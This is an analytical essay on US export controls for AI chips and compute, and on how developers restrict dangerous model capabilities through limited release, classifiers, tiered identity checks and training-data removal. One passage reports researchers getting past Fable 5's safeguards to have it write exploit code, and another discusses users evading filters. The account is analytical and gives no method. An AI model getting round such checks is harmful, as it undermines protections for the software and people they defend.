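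Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. But that month BIS, now under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and American allies.

The rule then stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for eighteen months, and companies were unsure which other requirements had lapsed with it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes industry confusion over Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that sales to these subsidiaries needed a licence wherever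 they were. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that BIS had suspended only certain new duties under the Diffusion Rule, and that the 2023 requirement had never stopped applying. Exporters that thought the suspension also covered the 2023 requirement may have broken the law for a year.

These reversals also matter to countries the United States does not regard as rivals. In early 2025 a data center company in Jakarta expected a licence requirement to start in May. By summer it faced none, and in November 2026 it faced a new one. Large data centers take years to plan and pay for, so an offer of chips that changes this often is worth less than its terms suggest.

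### Selling China an older chip

In January 2026 the United States became willing to sell China chips somewhat behind the best. BIS's new case-by-case review covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits allow Nvidia's H200, which computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory, but exclude the generation that followed it. The TPP ceiling is more than four times the 4,800 at which control begins. The H200 is weaker than the best chips American developers can buy, but it is still very good for both training and serving models.

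The conditions appeared in the Federal Register (2026). An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. Sales must comply with the existing prohibitions on military users. The applicant must list remote users in China and seven other places, and the company that receives the chips must screen its customers. Morgan Lewis's *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes the screening as a way to keep unauthorised parties, particularly those with ties to foreign militaries, from using the chips remotely. As written, these conditions come closer than the other rules to permitting civilian use of the chips while forbidding military use.

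In practice the separation depends on the recipient. The chips will be in a Chinese data center, and a company under Chinese law will decide who can use them and report the results to Washington. BIS can refuse the next licence if it learns of a breach, but it can't recover the chips. Canada and the United States were in much the same position when India used the CIRUS reactor to make plutonium.

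China and Macau together may also receive at most half as many units of a product as American customers have received for use at home. This cap protects American buyers from shortages, but it rises with American supply. If American customers received 200,000 H200s, Chinese customers could, subject to licensing, receive up to 100,000, more than enough to train a frontier model.

### Renting instead of selling

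A provider that rents out chips can see how many a customer uses and for how long, and it can end the lease. Renting also suits many civilian customers, since a university that needs a thousand chips for a month does not have to buy them.

The leader's control over rented chips depends on how the customer uses them. If the customer uses them to serve a model, the service stops when the lease ends. If it trains a model, it can copy the weights home, and ending the lease then only stops it from training the next one. The leader can therefore cut off a hospital that runs software on rented compute, but it can't take back a model that a company has already trained there. A leader that wanted to reassure hospitals and restrain rival developers would prefer that the hospital's access were secure and the company's gains revocable.

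American law long treated renting out compute much more leniently than selling chips. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took the same view of software that foreigners used on an American server without downloading it. As a result, a Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia chip could still rent time on one, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes.

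BIS now says the gap was narrower than this. 日本時事新聞 reports that, according to BIS, the existing controls already covered a data center abroad if a Chinese company bought the chips or was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about such earlier arrangements contestable. Either way, a Chinese company could rent many chips from an operator that had enough other customers.

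### The November 2026 rule

BIS closed much of this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to or for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

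Several provisions address obvious ways around the threshold. It applies to a single data center or to "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one cluster across three buildings. Nor can a Chinese company avoid it by using a middleman. According to 日本時事新聞, if a customer from elsewhere trains a model for a Chinese company, takes part in the training, or provides the company with models, its use counts as use "for" that company. The usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American parts does not apply.

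The rule also covers what happens after a sale. Suppose a data center in Malaysia buys chips to serve local customers, then takes on Chinese customers two years later. Once the Chinese customers' share passes the threshold, the owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centers that were already above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to obtain one. Those that continue without one face future export restrictions. BIS expects operators to investigate who owns and controls their customers, which is a demanding task because customers may have good reasons to conceal this.

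The limit seems to leave a gap because it applies to data centers rather than customers. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, provided it was a minority user at each. Training a single large model this way would be awkward because chips that train together have to exchange data constantly. But the arrangement would work well for serving models, since separate clusters can answer separate users. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train their models at home and serve them from abroad.

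The other main part of the rule requires a licence for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that chips will reach unapproved buyers. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The exemption for companies headquartered in the United States depends on monthly reports, as Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. It does not cover remote access, so an American cloud company in Singapore still needs a licence to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

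For Indonesia, this favours renting compute over owning chips. An American cloud company can build in Jakarta without a chip licence and lease compute to the local hospital, while an Indonesian company that wants to build there has to apply for one. The hospital may notice no difference for years, but a company that answers to the US government will own the chips, and Indonesia will have less of the technological independence that many recipients want.

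BIS estimated the rule's added paperwork at about 970 reports and $16,720 a year, according to 日本時事新聞. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. Some of the delayed business may still go ahead, but the rule's economic cost is clearly in lost and postponed computing, some of it for ordinary commercial use.

### What 758 chips can do

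Aggregate TPP is the sum of the individual chips' TPP, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so about 758 of them reach 12,000,000. It takes 2,500 chips that only just meet the 4,800 test to reach the same total.

In 90 days of training, the 758 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations. Each chip can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at full speed, but in practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate the cluster performs about 3 × 10^17 operations per second, and 90 days contain 7.8 million seconds.

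This is about seven times the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, but only one forty-third of the 10^26 operations at which the Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model's weights. The cluster would need more than ten years to reach 10^26, and training with 8-bit numbers could at best halve that time. To perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,500 H100s. The 10^26 figure is a round number chosen by regulators, and models below it can be powerful, especially as training methods improve. Still, the November threshold is far below the scale of training that the previous administration singled out.

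The same chips could also serve a finished model. A model performs roughly two operations for each weight it uses to read or produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. Fetching weights from memory takes so much time that we assume the chips reach only 10 percent of their full speed. At that rate, the cluster can process about 375,000 tokens per second, or 32 billion a day, with a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. If an ordinary user needs 10,000 tokens a day, enough for several questions with fairly long answers, the cluster can serve about 3.2 million people.

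Each of these assumptions could be wrong by a factor of two or three, and demand varies over the day, so the real number might be one million or ten million. Heavy use changes the number far more. A software agent that works around the clock might process 10 million tokens a day, and the cluster could run only about 3,200 such agents. The same agents could be used to fix bugs in a bank's software or to look for weaknesses in it.

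The same arithmetic gives the number of chips a country would need if everyone there used such a model daily, and how long those chips would take to perform 10^26 operations if their owner switched them to training.

| Task | H100s needed | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the November threshold | 758 | 10.6 years |
| Perform 10^26 operations in 90 days | 32,500 | 90 days |
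| Serve 280 million people, about the population of Indonesia | 65,500 | 45 days |
| Serve 1.4 billion people, about the population of China | 328,000 | 9 days |

This is a serious difficulty for any line that depends on the number of chips. On these assumptions, a leader cannot supply a large country with enough compute for civilian services but too little to train a frontier model, because serving the whole population takes more chips than a training run of 10^26 operations. A limit low enough to prevent the training run would leave most people without the service, unless they got it elsewhere. For a small country, the service takes fewer chips than the training run. Serving five million people would take about 1,200 chips, which would need almost seven years to perform 10^26 operations.

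The table overstates the danger by assuming that chips bought for serving could all train together. If they sit in many small clusters with ordinary internet connections between them, training one large model on them would be slow and difficult. A leader could supply chips on the condition that they stay scattered in this way. The November rule's test for linked data centers is already somewhat similar, since it treats connected chips more strictly than scattered ones. But developers now do a good deal of their training by having a model attempt many problems and rewarding its successes. Generating those attempts is much like serving, so scattered clusters can do it.

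### Quantity, nationality and use

BIS justifies the November rule by what people could do with the computing power, listing weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation". The text refers to both training and running advanced models. Yet the licence requirement depends on where a customer has its headquarters and how much compute the data center provides. A provider therefore needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s in Singapore to a Chinese drug company searching for antibiotics, but this rule doesn't require one for renting 500 to a Chinese military contractor, although other American controls on military users may block the deal.

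Commercial recommender systems are the only use that the rule exempts. According to 日本時事新聞, the rule defines these as AI that is only for ranking, filtering and recommending products or content based on users' behaviour and purchases. A system that also generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. BIS reasons that recommender systems pose less of a threat to national security. That is plausible for a shop that suggests shoes, but less obvious for a social media company whose recommender determines what hundreds of millions of people see, since disinformation is on BIS's list.

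The exemption shows that a rule about chips can distinguish between uses. But recommenders run on the same chips as chatbots, so the provider has to find out what its customer is computing and report it. A dishonest customer could still train a language model on chips it had rented for recommendations. BIS apparently judged this risk acceptable for one large and fairly well-defined industry. It could in principle write similar exemptions for medical imaging or weather forecasting, where the models are also narrow, but it has not. Chinese companies in these fields have to rely on case-by-case review once a data center passes the threshold, so whether civilian users get licences will depend on decisions that BIS has yet to make.

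It is also unclear whether the rule covers a Chinese company that only pays to use a model someone else hosts. Such a company does get "indirect access" to computing power in the ordinary sense of the words, and the rule counts a customer that provides models for a Chinese company. On that reading, an AI developer that rents a data center in Malaysia could exceed the threshold by selling subscriptions to Chinese companies. About 3,200 of the busy agents described above would be enough, and a single large Chinese company might well use that many.

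The contrary reading starts from BIS's older view that using software on someone else's server is not an export. Wiley Rein concludes that the new rule narrows this position materially but does not entirely overturn it. "Providing" a model might also mean handing over its weights rather than using it to answer questions. And the licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it probably does not cover chips that have never left the United States. On this reading, a developer could serve Chinese customers from Virginia without a licence but might need one to serve them from Johor.

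If hosted use does not count, a Chinese company can still buy the output of American chips without gaining the means to train a model on them, which is roughly what a policy of withholding capability while sharing benefits calls for. If it does count, the rule restricts one of the safer ways to share AI with a rival along with one of the more dangerous ways. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could settle whether hosted use counts when it revises the rule.

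## Drawing the line in models and hosted services

A company that hosts a model can check each request, so it can try to allow some uses and block others that the same weights support. It can limit access to chosen organisations, serve everyone but refuse dangerous requests or pass them to a weaker model, allow more to users who verify their identity, or remove dangerous knowledge during training. Developers tried all of these in 2026, and in June the US government briefly imposed its own restriction, based on nationality.

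### Giving the model to chosen organisations

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it for defence, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage.

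Mythos Preview was a general model, so withholding it because of its hacking ability also denied everyone else its other capabilities. For two months, a hospital that wanted help with discharge letters had to use a weaker model.

Outsiders still got some of the benefit. When the maintainers of OpenBSD repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including users in Jakarta and Beijing, and they keep the finished repair. By June 2 the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. But the partners scan their own code and widely used open-source programs, so nobody in the programme was likely to check the records system a local contractor had written for one Indonesian hospital.

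A dishonest employee of a partner, or a thief with a partner's login, could still misuse the model. Withholding it also doesn't stop other developers from training an equally capable model, and Anthropic expected them to do so before long. The programme therefore gave defenders a head start of uncertain length.

### Serving everyone, with exceptions

On June 9 Anthropic began selling much of the same capability to the public. Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, for the Glasswing partners, use the same underlying model with different safeguards. The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice. This happened in under 5 percent of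 sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The effect on individual users varies widely around that average. A novelist might never see the notice, while a biologist saw it on most questions about her own field. For programmers, the loss seems moderate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that on one set of coding tasks, the next version, Fable 5.1, scored 55.8 percent with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 60.9 percent.

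Much of the overblocking is deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, because a wider margin lets fewer harmful ones through. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model, and has since narrowed it. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in software, but it still passes on requests to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Anthropic expected this and other changes to reduce the cybersecurity filter's interruptions for its programming customers by about 60 percent.

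Letting a model find flaws but not exploit them is more sensible than blocking the whole topic, since a defender has to find a flaw to repair it. It is still imperfect because defenders also write exploits to check whether a flaw is real, and an attacker who gets a list of flaws from Fable can write the exploits without Fable's help.

Users also lost some privacy. Anthropic required that everything customers sent to Fable 5 be stored for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. A hospital that wanted to use the model on patient records had to accept this or get an exemption. Anthropic is now introducing a system in which business customers store the data on cloud machines they control.

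Anthropic thinks it probably can't stop every user from getting past the filter, so it tries to make evasion slow and expensive enough to notice. The filter also lets through an army's accounting and supply planning because they look like any company's.

### More for users who prove who they are

A filter that checks only the request can't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Tiered access addresses this by giving users different capabilities of the same model, depending on who they are or what they ask.

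Anthropic expanded its scheme for security work on October 6, 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
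| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | The same on critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual applicant shows a passport or other official photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration number and describes its security work. For the higher tiers, it must also run background checks and provide evidence such as certified staff or a redacted report from an earlier test. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier, so an Indonesian grid operator that wanted this access would need the cooperation of both.

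These demands take up honest users' time and reduce their privacy, and they are hardest on those with the least money. Even the lowest tier requires multi-factor login and access keys that the organisation replaces every week. Large banks already do this, but a provincial hospital may not, even though its weak security is why help would be valuable to it.

Anthropic also limits what an approved organisation can pass on. A security company can apply to use the model on clients' behalf, but under the managed-service option the clients receive only finished reports that its staff have reviewed. Clients can't query the model or see its raw answers, so they can have their networks tested without gaining a tool for attacking someone else's. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let outsiders query the model freely.

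The remaining danger comes from people who pass the checks. A state that wants access can set up a real security company, hire certified testers and wait a year. Anthropic records and monitors what approved users do and can withdraw access if it sees a violation, but by then the user may already have what it wanted.

### Removing knowledge during training

Filters and identity checks run on the host's machines, so they disappear once somebody else has the weights. A developer that publishes its weights has to change the model itself to withhold a capability. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, 2026, by removing cyberattack material from the training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). The previous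 Kimi model had scored 33 percent, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the gain. The weights became public on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

The effect is probably small because hacking relies on general skills. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill in programming and reasoning. A good programmer can read unfamiliar code, guess where it will fail and test the guess, and those are most of the skills a good hacker needs. Leaving out examples of attacks deprives the model of known techniques, but a capable model can work out many of them. A developer that also wanted to remove that ability would probably have to accept a model that is worse at programming.

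Removing knowledge from a model affects all users alike. A hospital's security team gets the same weakened model as a thief, and the developer can't restore the missing knowledge for a verified user unless it keeps another version. Anyone who holds the weights can try to put the knowledge back with further training. This takes some skill and effort, so removal may stop casual misuse of an open model, but it would do much less against a government.

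### Biology: the same knowledge for drugs and weapons

Medicine is one of the main benefits that a leader would want to share, but medical research often needs the same knowledge as weapons research, and sometimes the same materials. Makers of live vaccines grow the germ they want to protect people from. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives both examples to explain why a classifier has trouble separating good requests from bad ones.

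A more recent case comes from gene therapy, where some treatments use adeno-associated viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells. Designers of these viruses have to predict how a genetic change will affect the assembly of the outer shell. Anthropic tested its Mythos-class models on unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics, and they outperformed specialised protein models even though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The result also suggests that removing dangerous material from the training data would be an unreliable safeguard in biology, because a model can acquire an ability that nobody meant to teach it.

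Anthropic at first blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions. A patient who asked about a blood test, or a pupil who asked about cell division, was likely to get an answer from the weaker model. On August 7 the company released a more precise classifier, which reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85 percent in its tests. If the new classifier is right about those requests, Fable could have safely answered roughly six of every seven that the old one rerouted. Anthropic knew it was being too strict, but judged that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

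A filter for rare dangers can block a lot of harmless work. Suppose a host receives ten million biology requests a month, and 100 of them come from people planning harm. A filter that catches 90 percent of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest would stop 90 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. If widening the filter to catch 99 percent means wrongly blocking 20 percent of harmless requests, it would stop nine more dangerous requests and about 1.9 million more harmless ones. Since a single biological attack could kill a great many people, a company may reasonably prefer the wider filter, even though nearly everyone it blocks will be innocent.

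Since August, Fable has answered most questions from patients, students and doctors. It still doesn't answer requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, and Anthropic concedes that this makes it unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The loss could be large. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 chosen targets, a first step towards many drugs, and nearly half of the proteins tested in the laboratory worked. The usual rate is 10 to 15 percent, according to Anthropic. A clinic in Jakarta can use Fable to interpret a scan report, but a drug laboratory in the same city can't use it to design a drug. Patients there might eventually be able to buy a drug that a laboratory elsewhere designed with Mythos.

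How much capability rerouting withholds also depends on the model that takes over. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that in a later protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6 percent. If biology requests are rerouted to a model that scores nearly as high, almost all of the protection comes from that model's own filters.

OpenAI took a different approach in June 2026 with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in the life sciences. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the model was trained to answer sophisticated biology questions, although it still refuses plainly malicious ones. OpenAI also left out the automatic real-time blocking it uses on its widely available models. It relies mainly on vetting customers, who must show a legitimate research purpose, competent oversight and secure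 systems, and it then monitors how they use the model. Approved scientists lose little under this arrangement, but nobody else can use the model. If OpenAI approves the wrong institute, or someone inside a good one means harm, few safeguards remain to block that person's requests.

OpenAI's test results show how closely the useful and dangerous abilities are connected. The extra training raised the model's score from 55.8 to 63.2 percent on a test of predicting what will happen in real laboratory procedures, which OpenAI lists as a measure of benefit. It also raised the score from 44.1 to 53.3 percent on a test of finding and fixing errors in such procedures, which OpenAI lists as a measure of risk. Helping a scientist rescue a failed experiment takes much the same skill as helping a weapon-maker do so. But the model's score on a virology test fell from 53.7 to 51.2 percent, and OpenAI had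 not specifically trained it on virology. A developer may therefore be able to improve a model's ability in some parts of biology without improving it in the most dangerous one, even if general laboratory skill improves for everyone.

Both companies admit that these precautions hinder honest researchers. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". That programme is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Anthropic has a similar programme for biologists and enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government, but when Mythos 5.1 came out only US organisations could use it. OpenAI, by contrast, offered GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide, according to Tarre (2026) in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences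 research*.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the security nonprofit NTI, proposes a more systematic version. Developers would assign each biological AI tool a risk level and check users more carefully at higher levels. This suits narrow tools, but the host of a general model would have to grade requests or topics instead, which classifiers do badly.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

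On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals in every country, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. It arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

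A seller of chip clusters has a limited number of customers and can ask each for documents. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But a host may know little about such users beyond an email address and a payment card, so a rule that distinguishes them by nationality is very hard to apply overnight.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds cited in Lutnick's letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

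Mayer Brown, a law firm, considers both uses new. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated access over the internet as an export, contrary to what BIS had advised companies since 2009, and used a regulation about the intelligence services of particular countries to deny access to Canadians and Germans. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department has since withdrawn the order, so a court may never decide whether it did.

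The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If so, foreign spies could have got the same help elsewhere despite the order. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and officials may have worried more about what the next bypass would reveal.

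Access returned in stages. On June 26 Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. He ended the requirement for both models in a letter of June 30, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 returned at first only for a set of US organisations, while foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait.

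Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about misuse, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard. Anthropic presents these as its own commitments, so it is unclear whether the government made them a condition. Legitimate users got back a slightly more restrictive product, and foreign customers had learned that their access could end without notice.

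OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, went through a milder version of the same process. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to limit the model's release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. Axios reported that the government had approved these companies, but OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their names with the government.

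OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and short-term, and planned a broad release within weeks. It objected to making the arrangement permanent, saying in a blog post quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* that such a process keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners who need them". A short limited release gives testers time to find problems before the public does. But as with Mythos Preview, users who had no interest in hacking also had to wait, and this time the government helped decide who got access first.

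### Chinese companies in Singapore

In July it became clear that some Chinese companies could legally buy American AI. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent have subsidiaries in Singapore, and OpenAI and Google confirmed that they sell advanced AI to these subsidiaries, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, citing a Financial Times investigation. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies among firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military.

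The same subsidiaries have needed a licence since 2023 to buy an advanced American chip, but no such rule covered hosted models in general. For more than two weeks in June, the government barred a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office from Fable 5 because it was worried about Chinese intelligence, while Alibaba's subsidiary could legally pay to use a competing American model. The November rule on remote access might cover some of these sales, if the models run in data centers abroad and BIS decides that hosted use counts.

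The sales may not be a mistake. The subsidiaries never receive the weights, and a filter against hacking works on a Tencent employee as it does on anyone else. That may satisfy a leader that worries mainly about cyberattacks or biological weapons, but not one that wants to limit China's power in general.

A leader that wants to slow China at the frontier has a more specific reason for concern, because all three companies also develop AI models and could use American models to help with that work. Customers can also train a competing model on a model's answers, which would pass on some of the original's ability without transferring its weights. Anthropic has built filters against this.

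Anthropic has tried to restrict help with AI development directly. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards against work on frontier language models. Developers complained, and within a day or so the company apologised and promised to make the restriction visible, as Fortune (2026) reported. This kind of restriction withholds help with building AI while still letting companies use the model for bookkeeping, which is close to what a leader worried about the frontier would want. But it applies to a university in Ohio as well as to Alibaba. A rule based on nationality would spare the university, but a Chinese developer could get around it by buying through a middleman, as with chips.

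## Deciding what to offer

A country that leads in AI and has decided which chips and models to withhold must still choose what to offer instead. Foreign governments often don't ask for the benefits that are safest to share, and the cheapest benefits may reach people without any government's help.

### Resources, access and money

Clare and colleagues divide what a leader could share into resources for building AI, access to finished AI systems, and part of the money AI earns.

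The resources for developing AI are compute, skilled people, data, and knowledge of how to train models. Governments could pool compute and share it, as several states do with the physics equipment at CERN, or pay the cloud bills of developers in poor countries. Recipients could then build what they need, such as a model that works well in a language the leading models handle badly. But each resource is of little use without the others, and skilled people may emigrate. Reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022. Sharing resources is usually the most expensive kind of sharing for the leader, because its own developers can't use the chips it gives away. It is also the riskiest, because a cluster that trains a model of crop diseases can also train other models. Training courses and open collections of text in neglected languages are cheaper and safer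 to offer.

Access costs the leader less. Its companies already sell AI abroad, and serving an extra user costs them only the computing. Recipients can use the AI immediately if they can pay for it and get online. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of the average monthly income in low-income countries. About a third of the world's people had no reliable internet connection, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37 percent were online in 2023. Many people without a connection would benefit more from a mobile phone mast than from a better model. The risk of passing on capability is moderate if the leader hosts the model and high if it publishes the weights. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded China from their main services in January 2025, so offering ordinary access there would be a real concession, even though some Chinese companies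 now buy American AI through subsidiaries in Singapore.

Money is the most flexible benefit, because the recipient can spend it on clinics or roads if those matter more than AI. Companies could sign a "windfall clause", a promise to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold. Governments could tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid, or a public fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay dividends to people abroad. The obstacle is mostly political. Only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023. OpenAI began with a cap on investors' returns and a plan to pass the excess to its non-profit parent, but Clare and colleagues report that it was already planning to drop the cap to attract investors. Giving money doesn't teach anyone how to build AI, and a rival can't spend it on the best chips as long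 as the chip controls hold, but the rival can spend it on missiles.

Sharing money also has an advantage over sharing technology if the aim is to discourage a race. Clare and colleagues cite formal models in which sharing AI technology makes a race more likely, because a state that was too far behind to compete may then think it can win. A dividend doesn't directly close the gap in capability, and it makes losing the race less harmful.

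### Benefit or power: five cases

To tell benefit sharing from power sharing, we can ask what the delivery would let the recipient do to the giver if relations collapsed the next day.

A finished medicine gives the country receiving it almost no military advantage. Malaria tablets keep soldiers healthy as well as children, but that hardly changes the balance between two armies. Drugs and vaccines against germs that could serve as weapons are a rare exception, because a government that can protect its own troops could use such a weapon with less fear.

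A tutoring service is nearly as safe. The provider can switch it off, though pupils keep what they have learned. Better schooling will eventually give a country more engineers, but this takes decades, and any other aid to schools would do the same. The more immediate risk is that the tutor probably runs on a general model, which a determined pupil may manage to use for things other than schoolwork. A small model trained only for teaching would avoid this, but it would not teach as well.

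A coding agent, which writes, runs and tests software with little supervision, is much harder to classify. An Indonesian bank could use one to replace its old accounting system. A Chinese AI developer could use the same agent to speed up its own research, and a defence contractor could use it to write targeting software. The provider can withdraw the agent but not the programs it has already written. Offering the agent to a rival is a form of power sharing, even with filters against hacking, while offering it to a country with no frontier developers is mostly benefit sharing.

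Clare and colleagues list defensive applications among the options with fewer risks. But a defensive cyber tool can also find flaws in other people's software, so a leader may prefer to share only the repairs, which is what most of the world got from Project Glasswing. Even repairs shift power slightly, since the leader's intelligence agencies may depend on unrepaired flaws in a rival's networks. The leader might accept that loss because attacks on one country's hospitals and banks can spread to others. The United States set a precedent in space by sharing data on orbiting objects with other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions between satellites.

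The clearest example of power sharing is a national data center. On November 23, 2026, the US Department of Commerce announced that the government would authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the current administration's term for AI.) Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate in Qatar.

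Even if QAI's chips were no faster than H100s, 100,000 of them could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. Serving Qatar's roughly three million people would take only about 700, on the assumptions used earlier for Indonesia. The deal includes rules on physical access, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance. But if relations broke down, Qatar would still have QAI's chips. The American companies could shut down their own service, but the buildings would still be in Qatar. The US government presumably accepts this risk because Qatar is a partner with no frontier developer of its own, and because the chips will bring in tens of billions of dollars.

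### When growth becomes power

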